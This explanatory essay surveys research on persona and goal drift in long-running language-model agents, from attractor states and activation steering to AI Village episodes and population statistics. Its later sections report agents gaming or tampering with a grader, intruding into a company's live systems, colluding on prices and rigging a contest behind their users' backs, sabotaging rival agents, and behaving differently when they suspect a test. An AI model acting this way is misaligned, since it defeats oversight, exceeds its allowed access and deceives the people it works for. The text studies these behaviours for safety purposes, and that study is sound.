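The Claude 4 system card (2025), the safety report Anthropic released with the model, describes conversations between two instances of Claude Opus 4 that were given only open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the instances soon discussed consciousness or their own existence, then thanked each other profusely and used spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank messages. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and says it did not train the model to do this. An attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into from different starting points.

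The card also reports word counts from 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them, about 96 times on average, and "eternal" in 99.5%. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. The card gives no exact figure for how many conversations ended in the spiritual state. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) states that more than 90% went through the whole progression to symbols, but in the card that figure describes only the early shift to discussing consciousness.

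When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically before any spiritual phase. Even in automated safety tests that gave the model a specific job or role, about 13% of interactions reached the spiritual state within 50 turns. In one, Opus 4 began by laying out a network of darknet nodes for an auditor that was trying to elicit dangerous behaviour, and ended with lines about a gateless gate. Anthropic's account of its shop cites the system card in a footnote on the "eternal transcendence" messages between Seymour Cash and Claudius.

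One explanation is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's warmth and curiosity, and these increases add up over many turns. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares this to chains of AI-generated images, in which each picture is a copy of the last and a small bias grows into a caricature. A second copy isn't strictly necessary, though. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) reports that single instances of GPT, Claude and Gemini models made first-person claims of experience when prompts kept them focused on their own processing.

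### Later models

Anthropic repeated the experiment for its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), with 200 conversations of 30 turns per model. The bliss ending appeared in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation onwards. Newer models didn't settle into ordinary conversation, however:

| Model | Most common topic | How conversations ended |
|---|---|---|
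| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Bliss in 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The performative side of the exchange (46%) | Single emoji in 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty, mostly about its own experience (50%) | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

Anthropic reports that consciousness was the main topic in fewer than 5% of Mythos Preview's conversations, compared with 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's. Some of that drop may come from how Anthropic classified topics, because asking another copy what its experience is like is very close to discussing consciousness. Anthropic also observes that, across models, the conversations lack direction without an outside objective. Some pairs made up a small task, but it faded within a few turns.

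Lopez-Sola and colleagues reached a different result for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran five conversations of 60 messages for each of seven models, and a judge model sorted stretches of each conversation into six phases. The team treats the last two phases as the bliss state. Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached those phases within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

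The two teams probably counted different things. Anthropic's bliss category consists of long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. Lopez-Sola and colleagues count any "spiritual/meditative convergence" as well as "symbolic compression", which could include quiet meditation or bare symbols that Anthropic would put in another category. The judge was itself Sonnet 4.5, and five conversations per model is a small sample. Newer Claude models have very likely lost the ecstatic style, but it is less certain that they have lost the tendency towards spiritual talk.

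Conversations of this kind also affect a model's later answers. Lopez-Sola and colleagues placed each finished conversation in a model's context and asked the model 42 questions about its view of the world. The models became more likely to answer that nature is conscious and that truth and morality are relative, and less likely to favour mechanistic explanations. The full conversation changed more answers than its opening prompt did alone. Since the whole transcript was still in context, this doesn't show whether the change would persist if a short note replaced the transcript.

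Ko and Geiping tested whether models in conversation each settle into their own habits or all settle into the same ones. They had two agents debate a controversial topic for 20 turns and converted each message into a list of numbers representing its content and style. When both agents were copies of the same model, conversations across 20 topics started out similar for all the models but ended differently depending on the model. For each model, they divided the distance between its endings and the nearest other model's endings by the spread of its own. This ratio ranged from 1.5 to 4.1, and a ratio above 1 means that the endings are separate.

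When different models were paired, each moved towards the way the other's conversations usually end, though unequally. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly influenced its partners, which picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. In a group chat like the AI Village, one model's manner could therefore spread to the others without any of them repeating a false claim. The experiment measured only text, so it can't show whether a model that adopts Haiku's manner has also changed its self-conception.

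### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as a way to find a character trait inside a model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. Researchers prompt the model to show the trait, for instance flattery, and then to show its opposite. They record the average activations during each set of replies and subtract one from the other:

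v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

Here h̄⁺ is the average with the trait and h̄⁻ the average without it, both taken at one layer of the model. The result v is a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers can then measure how far a new reply lies along v, which gives a score for the trait, or push the model along v while it writes:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applied this to 53 traits in open-weight models, individually and in pairs.

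*Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that the 2025 work showed persona vectors predict and control the personality changes caused by retraining a model on narrow data. A long-running agent's weights usually stay the same, so this result doesn't directly apply. But an operator with access to the activations could take the same measurement each time the agent reads its notes, and would see any rise in flattery over the weeks even if the agent never mentioned it.

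### The assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that represents the model's usual character as a whole. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each, under five prompts per role. They then averaged the activations over each role's 1,200 replies. The roles differed mainly in how much they resembled a helpful assistant. The default character lay at one extreme, 0.03 of the full range from the edge.

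They then defined the assistant axis as the average activation in the default character minus the average over the fully played roles. When they pushed the models slightly away from the assistant end, the models adopted other identities more readily. Llama and Gemma began writing mystical, theatrical prose when pushed further.

To see what moves a model without such a push, the team ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with other models playing the users. Coding and writing help kept the models in their usual range. Conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI took all three models far towards the other end. Lu and colleagues then grouped the users' messages by their effect:

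| Messages that moved the model away | Messages that kept it in place |
|---|---|
| Pressing it to reflect on its own processes | Bounded tasks, such as writing a checklist |
| Demanding to know what its experience is like | Technical questions |
| Asking for a particular authorial voice | Editing and refinement |
| Disclosing emotional distress | Practical how-to questions |

The content of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mainly on the latest message and less on its previous position. This suggests that ordinary work can bring a model back to the assistant range. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of inside information and complied with harmful requests. After several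 how-to questions, its replies returned to the assistant range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

Moving away from the assistant end carries some risk. The team gave Qwen a role, asked an unrelated question, then made a harmful request. Across the models, the first reply's position correlated moderately (r = 0.39 to 0.52) with how often the second reply was harmful. Distance alone doesn't determine conduct, since "angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that every model with room to improve gave safe replies to harmful requests more often after self-conversations. An arithmetic conversation had a similar effect on DeepSeek V4 Flash, so spiritual content was probably not the main cause.

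Lu and colleagues also tested a way to hold a model in place, which they call activation capping. It changes the activations only when they fall below a chosen point on the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The term ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's current position along the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If v has length 1, τ is 5 and the model is at 3, the bracket equals −2, so the formula adds 2 units along v to bring the model up to 5. The formula does not change a position of 7. With τ set near the assistant's typical position, capping reduced harmful replies to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

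The evidence comes from simulated users and medium-sized open models that did not reason before answering. Capping also requires access to a model's internals, which the operator of a shop that uses its model through an API doesn't have. The operator could still apply the finding about messages, for instance by giving the agent bounded tasks at quiet times.

### Does a model become what its prompt says it is?

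Lu and colleagues gave the models roles, such as economist, lawyer or debugger, and asked them questions such as "Where did you come from?" They chose 50 roles close to the assistant end because models typically took on such roles without giving up their identity as an AI. When told it was an economist, Qwen answered that Alibaba's Tongyi Lab had developed it. When the researchers pushed it away from the assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo. As a debugger, it said it was Alex Carter, a developer with more than a decade of experience.

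A job title in the prompt was therefore usually not enough to make these models claim to have lived a human life, but a title combined with a shift in internal state was. The invented details resemble those in Anthropic's account of Claudius and its contract signing, though nobody measured Claudius's activations. Of the three models, Qwen tended to claim to be a person, Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman characters with software-like names, and Llama did both about equally often.

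Models can act on an assigned identity far more than they believe in it. Lu and colleagues prompted models to be someone likely to help with a harmful request, such as an extremist. The models gave harmful replies to 65% to 89% of these prompts, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received the question alone. The prompts came from a collection built to break models' safeguards, so the rate for ordinary roles would be lower.

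Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave models single-sentence identities. "You are an AI agent" and "You are a philosopher" changed few of the models' answers about the world. "You are a tax accountant" changed more, and moved them towards accepting hierarchical authority. Adding that the accountant "helps clients evade taxes" changed the most. But models given this last identity refused more harmful requests about chemistry, biology and medicine, so it didn't make them act like criminals in general. They also refused many more harmless requests. The sentence may have made them more cautious.

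Neither test included a company officer. The closest case is still Seymour Cash, which took on a chief executive's tone but was no stricter with money. In the experiments, too, a role prompt readily changes a model's tone and opinions, but its effect on decisions depends on the role and on what the model has been trained to refuse.

### Real coding sessions

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, measured persona drift in 57 coding sessions that developers had donated, one of which ran to 9,643 agent steps. Asking an agent about itself in the middle of its work could change what it does afterwards. The team therefore copied the session at a chosen point, told the copy to set the task aside, asked it a question and then threw the copy away. They asked each model the same questions after a meaningless text of equal length. A judge scored the answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like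 an assistant), and

drift gap = score after filler − score after the real session

When asked for its favourite programming language after filler, a model would say it had no preferences, but after hours of real work it chose Python. In the main comparison, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30, and the largest gap among the fully tested models was 0.83, for Claude Haiku 4.5. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 had almost none.

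Drift usually appeared early in the session and did not keep growing. Summarising the conversation did not reset it, since the gap changed by only 0.03 on average over 169 summaries. A reminder of about 78 tokens, telling the model that it was an AI assistant without preferences or opinions about the user, brought nearly all models back to the top score. Repeating the instructions worked just as well, so the reminder seems to be a general way of getting a model to behave formally.

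This drift is probably not a change in self-conception. Answers to direct questions about identity scored near the top of the scale with or without the coding session, and the shift was in tone and stated preferences. The measured effect also depends on the judge model. Claude Sonnet 5's average gap over all 57 sessions was 0.165 with the main judge, but the average was positive with some of the five judge models and negative with others.

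Ding and colleagues' results seem to contradict those of Lu and colleagues, who found that coding keeps a model steady, but the two teams measured different things. Lu and colleagues measured activations during the coding itself. Ding and colleagues interrupted the work with a personal question, which is close to the kind of message that moves a model on the assistant axis. An agent may therefore be steady while it works but less so when a customer asks about its feelings.

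### Identity in agents with memory

Most of these experiments last only minutes. Lu and colleagues' conversations had at most 15 turns, and Lopez-Sola and colleagues' had 60 messages. The coding runs lasted much longer, but each was a single session, and no model in these tests received notes it had written about itself in earlier sessions.

Work on agents that do keep such notes has mostly produced definitions and benchmarks so far. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) proposes several measures. It treats the parts of an agent's setup that define its identity as a state s, and uses a distance d between states, where 0 means identical. Identifiability is 1 if the current state is close enough to the intended one, and otherwise 0:

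I(s) = 1 if d(s, s_ref) ≤ δ

Continuity compares each state with the one before:

C = 1 − d(s_now, s_before)

An agent can score high on continuity and still lose its identity. If its self-description moves by 0.02 in the same direction every session and the tolerance δ is 0.2, continuity is 0.98 each time, but from the eleventh session the agent no longer counts as the same agent. A third measure, consistency, measures how similar the answers to a question about identity are across repeated runs. It can't detect a stable error, because an agent that always says it is wearing a blue blazer is perfectly consistent.

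*The Situated Identity Test* (2026) addresses that weakness by checking where a claim comes from. It tests whether an agent claims as memories only events in its own recorded history, and treats this as a separate ability from staying in character or looking up stored facts correctly. A model playing a character called Mara can easily invent a plausible past event, but the test counts the claim as a violation if the event isn't in her record. Claudius would have failed for claiming to have visited Evergreen Terrace, however well it played a shopkeeper.

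*Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) gives deployed agents an explicit description of who they are and tests whether they can recall it, act on it, protect it, update it when authorised and restore it. In comparisons across models, agents left out some parts of the description and kept others. The results also depended on the wording of the prompts, the label the agent saw at startup and the choice of evaluator, so a small change in an agent's score from one month to the next may not reflect a change in the agent.

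Operators can specify an agent's identity directly instead of relying on its notes. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes Ada, an agent that runs on a Claude Sonnet model with no memory of its own between sessions. At every call, the software inserts a fixed sentence saying who Ada is, and every session includes a card listing eleven values and the ways each can go wrong. The software also adds sample replies from real sessions and retrieves relevant memories. This setup protects Ada's self-conception much as the Village's prompt protects the weekly goal, but the retrieved memories can still work against that protection, as they did in Tallam's experiment.

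Ding and colleagues' method of questioning a copy would work for such agents too. A researcher could take one agent's notes from the Village's dataset, load each successive month's notes into a fresh copy of the same model, ask each copy who it is, and compare the answers with those of a copy that has no notes. Every copy could receive the same substitute for the unpublished Village prompts, so that only the notes differ.

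## Drift, error or role-play: explaining the episodes

Nobody has published that comparison for any agent in the Village or the shops, so the best-known episodes, such as the shopkeeper in a blazer and the agent that begged to be rescued, still have several possible explanations. Most people who retell these episodes just pick one explanation.

### Six explanations

The simplest explanation is incompetence. Second Thoughts' *GPT-5* says Claudius resumed its discounts because it learned a lesson and "quickly forgot it again", and explains Claudius's claim to be human in much the same way. An incompetent agent still pursues its assigned goal but does so badly.

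Another possibility is that the agent is role-playing a character suggested by the text in its context. Anthropic wrote that Claudius seemed to snap into "roleplaying as a real human". Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest a reason in *The Persona Selection Model*. A model first learns to imitate many characters from existing text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Because many of those characters are human, the model sometimes plays the Assistant as a literal human. The paper's examples include Claudius's blazer and o3's claim to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. Marks and his colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this idea explains.

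Developers also train their models to please people. After the second phase of its shop experiment, Anthropic suspected that its agents had made decisions as "a friend who just wants to be nice" would.

Other people and agents can also influence an agent. *The Best Lack All Conviction* describes a stranger who quoted two lines of Yeats to Claude Opus 4.5 and told it that remembering them was of the utmost importance. Opus 4.5 saved them in its memory under "CRITICAL". Davis then asked it whether its training to follow instructions made it too "gullible" for long tasks in which others can send it messages. Kozobarich and Horwitz watched the Village's Claude agents stop attempting tasks because the Gemini agents had described imaginary bugs in confident technical language.

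The scaffold may be at fault. Anthropic thought many of Claudius's mistakes very likely came from a lack of careful prompts and easy-to-use tools. In Thing of Things' interview *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, one of the Village's operators says its agents used to pretend to do things, and that this improved when the operators added an instruction to actually do them.

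Finally, the agent's goal may really have changed. This is compatible with some of the other explanations, because training, other agents or a poor scaffold could each cause a lasting change of goal. Incompetence and role-play are the explanations that compete with it.

### Tests that separate them

An agent's next action depends on the model p, the system prompt S, the notes M and recent events R. Three of the tests each change one of these and keep the rest fixed.

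If an operator clears an agent's recent messages and the behaviour stops, it depended on those messages, as a passing role would. If it continues, the cause is in the notes, the prompt or the weights. The Village's scaffold automatically clears recent messages after about 40 actions, so any behaviour that lasted for days there has its cause in one of those three places.

A researcher can find out what the notes contribute by giving them to a fresh copy of the model and comparing it with a copy that has none. Dabas and colleagues made a similar comparison between biased and neutral memories. The biased memories degraded the models' tool settings even when a memory system chose what to store and retrieve, and even when only a small share of the retrieved memories was biased.

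Tallam has designed the equivalent test for an agent's self-description. After the researcher edits the description and then restores the original, the agent either keeps the memories it collected in between or loses them. The deciding figure is

R_residue = drift with memories kept / drift with memories cleared

The description is the same in both conditions, so only the memories differ. The denominator won't be exactly zero, because a model's answers vary between runs. A ratio well above 1 would mean that the change comes from the memories. Tallam originally registered a different ratio, which compared the cleared agent with one under the edited description. That ratio is below 1 almost by definition, since an agent with its old description and no new memories is the original agent.

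The Village's operators sometimes start a "side village" of agents with fresh memories. Tekofsky told Thing of Things that the fresh Claude agents wouldn't open a Twitter account, some on ethical grounds, and that persistent agents sometimes accept what fresh ones refuse, though she isn't sure why. The comparison is also imperfect because the operators had helped the persistent agents set up their accounts.

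If the behaviour disappears when operators switch to a newer model, the old model's weights probably contributed to it, although operators often improve the tools and prompts in the same months.

The other two tests require only a good record of what the agent said and did. Errors tend to push decisions in different directions, while a changed goal should push them the same way week after week. A changed goal should also affect the agent's actions, whereas role-play can be limited to what it says, as it apparently was when a Village agent praised its own mahjong moves.

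A false belief can pass all of these tests. An agent convinced that its computer is broken will still be convinced after its context is cleared, will show the same tendency every week and will act on the belief. Correcting the belief and checking whether the agent goes back to its assigned work helps distinguish error from drift.

### The five episodes

The table applies the tests to the published accounts.

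| Episode | Outlasted a cleared context? | Fresh copy, with and without the notes? | Kept one direction? | In actions too? | Gone with newer models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blazer | Unknown | Never run | No, over within two days | Partly | No repeat reported |
| Discounts | Probably | Never run | Mostly | Yes | No, they became refunds |
| "Transcendence" | Unknown | Only without notes | Yes, while it lasted | None reported | Disputed |
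| Spreadsheets | Yes | Never run | Yes, for months | Yes | Not in GPT-5, apparently in GPT-5.2 |
| Trapped Gemini | Yes | Never run | It relapsed after corrections | Yes | Only in part |

In the blazer episode, Claudius kept trying to serve its customers while claiming to be human, so nothing suggests that its goal changed. Role-play best explains the form the episode took, but not why it happened that night and on no other reported occasion. Anthropic could investigate this by giving twenty fresh copies of Sonnet 3.7 the Slack messages up to the first quarrel and counting how many claim to have a body, but it hasn't reported doing so.

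Forgetting could explain why Claudius dropped its plan to end the discounts, but not why it gave them in the first place. An agent with no memory of the plan falls back on what its training favours, which here was giving people what they asked for. Futurism reports that an agent running a kiosk for Wall Street Journal reporters, with a starting balance of $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. That agent presumably had none of Claudius's notes, so training and customer pressure seem a more likely explanation for its behaviour than drift.

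The conversations about "transcendence" apparently happened on more than one night, with ordinary trading in between, since Anthropic's staff "sometimes" woke up to them. Pairs of fresh Claude copies have ended up in similar conversations without any notes. Anthropic doesn't report that the shop's prices or orders changed as a result. This looks like a habit that two copies of the model fall into when nobody else is talking to them.

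o3's spreadsheet habit comes closest to a real departure from its goals, but o3 seems likely to have had the habit when it joined the Village, in which case nothing drifted. Running a fresh o3 in a side village would be an easy way to check, but the published tests of one only asked it to open a Twitter account or build a website.

**The trapped Gemini.** Carrigan (2026), in *Why we need a machine sociology #5*, reproduces the July 2025 plea in which Gemini 2.5 Pro blamed "a fundamentally broken environment" and denied any lack of strategy or effort. By 2026, this mistaken belief about the world had led it to take up a different task. Nobody has published a test of whether a fresh Gemini would go the same way, but the model does seem prone to this. Marks and colleagues cite a report that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expresses panic when it plays Pokémon, and that its reasoning seems to get worse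 when it does. Kozobarich and Horwitz showed their essay to a Gemini model outside the Village, which replied that it too would "probably" become a Bug Czar in the right context, but it had just read an essay suggesting this.

Gemini's later record also shows how much an agent's behavior depends on text. According to AI Digest, in November 2026 the agent was reviewing other agents' code as part of an assigned goal. Four of its own contributions in a row had failed and held up the team, and the project's leaders had made it work with a newer Gemini model. It now describes this as the true beginning of its engineering career. If the weights were the same throughout, they can't by themselves explain why it fought an imaginary adversary in June and reviewed code as assigned in November. Gemini would be a good first subject for the month-by-month comparison of notes.

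### Do better models solve the problem?

The case that newer models drift less is fairly strong. The Village's newer agents stay on task longer than those of early 2025, and the newer models in Menon and colleagues' trading simulation kept their goal under pressure that made GPT-4o mini drift. Tekofsky told Thing of Things that she expects some small quirks, such as agents that keep posting after agreeing to wait, to disappear very quickly, though she leaves open which other traits will last. Futurism also contrasts the failure in the newsroom with the later success of Claude Opus 4.6, which beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on Vending-Bench 2. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the simulation, unlike the newsroom, had no journalists trying to get items such as a PlayStation for free.

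But most of the evidence for improvement comes from agents that started without an earlier run to continue. Several models that kept their goal from a fresh start drifted when they took over GPT-4o mini's run. Researchers have begun to study model swaps directly, and *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) does so in agents that work across several sessions. A better model is less likely to write bad notes, but it can still act on existing ones.

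Newer models also have their own faults, some of which come from pursuing the assigned goal too hard. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes simulated shops in which Claude Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered offering a competitor a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization", then went ahead with the collusion. In a later contest, reported in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the most money, $11,182 on average. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both kept pursuing profit, so a goal drift score would be close to perfect for both.

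Menon and colleagues see a related risk in preventing drift. They argue that an agent's inability to stick to a goal for long currently limits how far it could deceive or manipulate anyone. An agent that never drifted would lack that limit and might also be harder to correct.

Good scores mean less if a model suspects that it is being tested. Some agents in the Village reason this way, and Menon and colleagues saw it in a few of their transcripts. Suspicion could make a model behave better, which would make the newest models look steadier than they are. But Menon and colleagues suggest that it might also make a model behave worse, by following the latest user message to show how flexible it is. Fable 5 fixed prices despite its remark about a simulation. Nobody has measured how much such suspicion changes drift scores, so evidence of improvement should come more from long deployments than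 from tests the models may recognise.

Better models seem to have removed many of the crude failures of 2025, but they haven't been shown to remove an agent's dependence on text that it or an earlier model wrote.

### How much a strange episode proves

Researchers disagree about how to read stories of this kind. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, compares research claiming that models scheme, or covertly pursue goals of their own, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Many people were impressed when a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, counted the signs, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting them. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was mostly a repeated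 request for an orange.

The critics mainly complain that the AI research relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions and uses words such as "pretending" too freely. A famous anecdote is that GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, and lied to him to get past a test meant to block bots. Retellings seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing.

Much of this applies to the shops. Anthropic's employees immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave, and it first claimed to have a body during an argument with a human. Anthropic reports only that Seymour Cash's nights happened "sometimes". Agents that do their jobs also get less coverage. Tekofsky calls Claude Sonnet 3.7 the Village's reliable baseline for months, but it gets far less attention than Gemini. Kozobarich and Horwitz wrote the fullest portrait of the two Geminis, and they say it is far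 from rigorous.

As a made-up example, suppose each agent has one strange day in 200. A village of 27 agents running every weekday would produce nearly three such days a month, enough material for a newsletter even if every agent behaves sensibly 99.5% of the time.

A single anecdote can refute a claim that something never happens. One agent's statement that it would wear a blazer refutes the idea that a capable model always knows it is software, and no control group is needed. Broader claims require counts, which some operators have started to provide. AI Digest, for example, searched its agents' reasoning for intentions to fabricate. In the Fable 5 tests, that model started every cartel in the first five runs, but the testers thought five runs were too few and ran 24 more.

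The argument about language is harder to settle. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a villain doesn't reveal the actor's own beliefs or predict what the actor will do elsewhere. Marks and colleagues agree that a model is something like an actor or author, but they conclude that it is sensible to talk about the character's beliefs and goals because users deal with the character.

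Marks and colleagues have the stronger argument for long-running agents, because the role-play doesn't end. The agent's notes return it to the same role every morning, and its emails and purchases are real. An operator whose agent has played a besieged hero for three weeks has lost three weeks of work, whatever the model "really" believes. The actor comparison is still useful for choosing a remedy, since it suggests changing the script before blaming the actor. That worked in Gemini's case, at least for a while.

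## From a few agents to a population

Gemini 2.5 Pro had fifteen other agents to talk it out of believing in its adversary, and human operators who set it a new goal most weeks. Companies already run too many agents for anyone to look after in this way. In September 2026, OpenAI had roughly 10,000 agents working at once on one famous problem about fluid flow. Lo and Zhao (2026) use this example in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* to show how many agents can depend on the same technology.

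Agents in a population read each other's notes, so one agent's mistake can become another's starting point, as o3's invented contact list did. Successors inherit notes and unfinished work, and may continue in a drifted direction, as the newer models did when they took over GPT-4o-mini's trading run. Some notes and agents also last longer than others, and the traits that help them last become more common, whether or not those traits serve the operator's goal. Many agents also run on identical weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

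Agents in the AI Village already select among notes, because they write far more than they reread. Kozobarich found onboarding guides that agents never show to newcomers, and lists of lessons that later agents had to learn again. Most notes therefore affect no one, while the few that agents do read have a large influence. Operators also select among agents, as AI Digest did when it removed o3. If an operator copies the notes of the agent that looks best into a hundred new agents, it also copies whatever made that agent look better than it was.

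### From one episode to a rate

Suppose someone watches one agent for one month and sees an episode like the night Claudius claimed to be human. If a share p of all agent-months contain such an episode, the chance of seeing one in a single month is also p. A standard 95% confidence interval excludes only values of p that would make the observation less than 2.5% likely, so any rate from 2.5% to 100% remains possible. Even this range is too narrow, because the calculation assumes that the watcher picked the month in advance, whereas most people heard of Claudius because of the episode.

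A clean record also settles less than it seems to. The chance that 300 agent-months pass without an episode is

(1 − p)^300

and this falls to 5% when p is about 1%. A rate of nearly 1% a month is therefore still compatible with 300 uneventful months. The Village's 27 agents would need eleven months to supply that many, and because they share a chat, their months aren't independent and the true limit would be looser.

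At 1% a month, a million agents would have 10,000 episodes every month. Most might be as harmless as the blazer episode, but no team of humans could read 10,000 logs to find the harmful ones. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 agent-months without an episode, which is more than 90 years of the Village or three months of 10,000 agents. Only organisations that run very many agents could collect that much data, and they would have to count the months without episodes as carefully as the months with them.

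Collections of incidents can't replace such a count. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 56 of its 695 incidents (8%) as accumulated drift, meaning that an agent's behaviour moved away from its role or from what the user currently wanted. In 43 of the 56, the agent had relatively little autonomy, and the drift came mostly from what it had retained from earlier exchanges. Nobody knows how many agents had no incident, so the 8% can't be converted into a rate per agent.

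### Do individual drifts cancel out?

Episode rates matter most where one bad case does damage. For behaviour that adds up, such as the discounts that thousands of shop agents offer, the average matters more. If some agents drift towards generosity and others towards stinginess, the average could stay where the operators set it.

Let s² be the variance of the agents' drifts, which measures how widely they scatter. Let r be the correlation between the drifts of any two agents, which is 0 if the drifts are unrelated and 1 if they move together. The variance of the average over N agents is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

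(N s² + N(N − 1) r s²) / N² = s²(r + (1 − r)/N)

As N grows, the part divided by N disappears and r remains. With 10,000 agents, the standard deviation of the average is:

| Correlation r | Standard deviation of the average | Independent agents that would give the same result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01s | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.10s | 99 |
| 0.1 | 0.32s | 10 |

With a correlation of only 0.1 between agents, averaging over 10,000 of them reduces variation no more than averaging over ten independent agents. With a million agents, the standard deviation of the average would still be 0.32s, where s is the standard deviation for one agent. Shared weights are an obvious source of correlation, as are shared instructions, websites and chat.

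The formula also leaves out any tendency the agents share. Claudius and Seymour Cash both tended to give things away, and averaging over any number of such agents would not remove that tendency, even at r = 0. Averaging also doesn't help with harms that an opposite error can't offset. An agent that guards its customer database too closely doesn't make up for one that leaks its own.

### Copies of one model

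Nobody has measured r for the goals of long-running agents. The nearest evidence is in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which describes experiments with groups of Claude models. In an early version of a test in which agents built a game together, 18 of 30 named their working copy of the code "mvp-game-loop", although they could have chosen almost any name. Two agents picked at random would have chosen the same name at least 35% of the time. In a writing workshop, several agents titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", with no guidance on the subject.

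Agents with the same prompt made those matching choices at the start of a task, so the choices are weak evidence of whether the agents would still match after months. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, since they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. The island experiment supports this, because its 13 copies of one model developed different habits within 30 hours. The mixed town in Emergence World suggested that a model's neighbours matter too. But agents whose notes have diverged may still react alike when they meet the same situation. When Anthropic gave agents a shared system with limited capacity and no way to coordinate, the agents flooded it with automatic requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million.

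A more serious case comes from a capability evaluation at OpenAI in 2026. Lo and Zhao report that roughly 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in an intrusion into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents did not drift slowly, and their shared task may explain their behavior as well as their shared weights do. Still, hundreds of agents left the intended task in the same direction at once, and averaging fails when this happens.

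Anthropic also studied what happens to assigned goals when agents encounter one another. It told three copies of a model to port the same software, each to a different programming language, without telling them about the others. The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed rival programs, and disguised their own code as a competitor's. Anthropic did 120 runs per model, each lasting up to four hours. Most runs with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never resolved, while 98% with the newer Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

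In several episodes, though, Mythos 5 agents reached a truce by agreeing to a performance contest between the languages. The agent assigned to use Rust planned to propose criteria that looked neutral but favoured Rust. The other two accepted defeat and gave up what their users had asked for. Within hours, they had drifted from their assigned goals through a deal that their users knew nothing about. Many of the other truces ended with the agents asking a human to step in, which is what an operator would want but works only if a human is available.

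### Moltbook

Most experiments with larger populations of agents have taken place in games or on the internet. In Project Sid (2024), the company Altera AI put large groups of agents into the video game Minecraft, where they took on specialised roles, managed resources together and spread norms, including a religion. According to Akkil and colleagues, the experiment lasted four hours, or 12 days in the game, and used models from a single vendor. That was too short to show whether the norms would last.

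Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents only, opened on 28 January 2026 and had more than 150,000 agents within three days. Its agents run on OpenClaw, the scaffold that Agents of Chaos also used. They debated their own consciousness, founded a religion about crustaceans called Crustafarianism, and posted manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. If they had come up with all this on their own, it would be the most striking evidence so far of how a population changes its members' goals and self-conceptions.

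But humans had a large part in it. The security company Wiz reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that the site's whole database was open to anyone who looked. The database listed 1.5 million registered agents but only 17,000 human owners, and humans could post as agents by sending the site a simple request. This undermines some research on the site, such as *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), which describes Moltbook as having no human users in the interaction loop.

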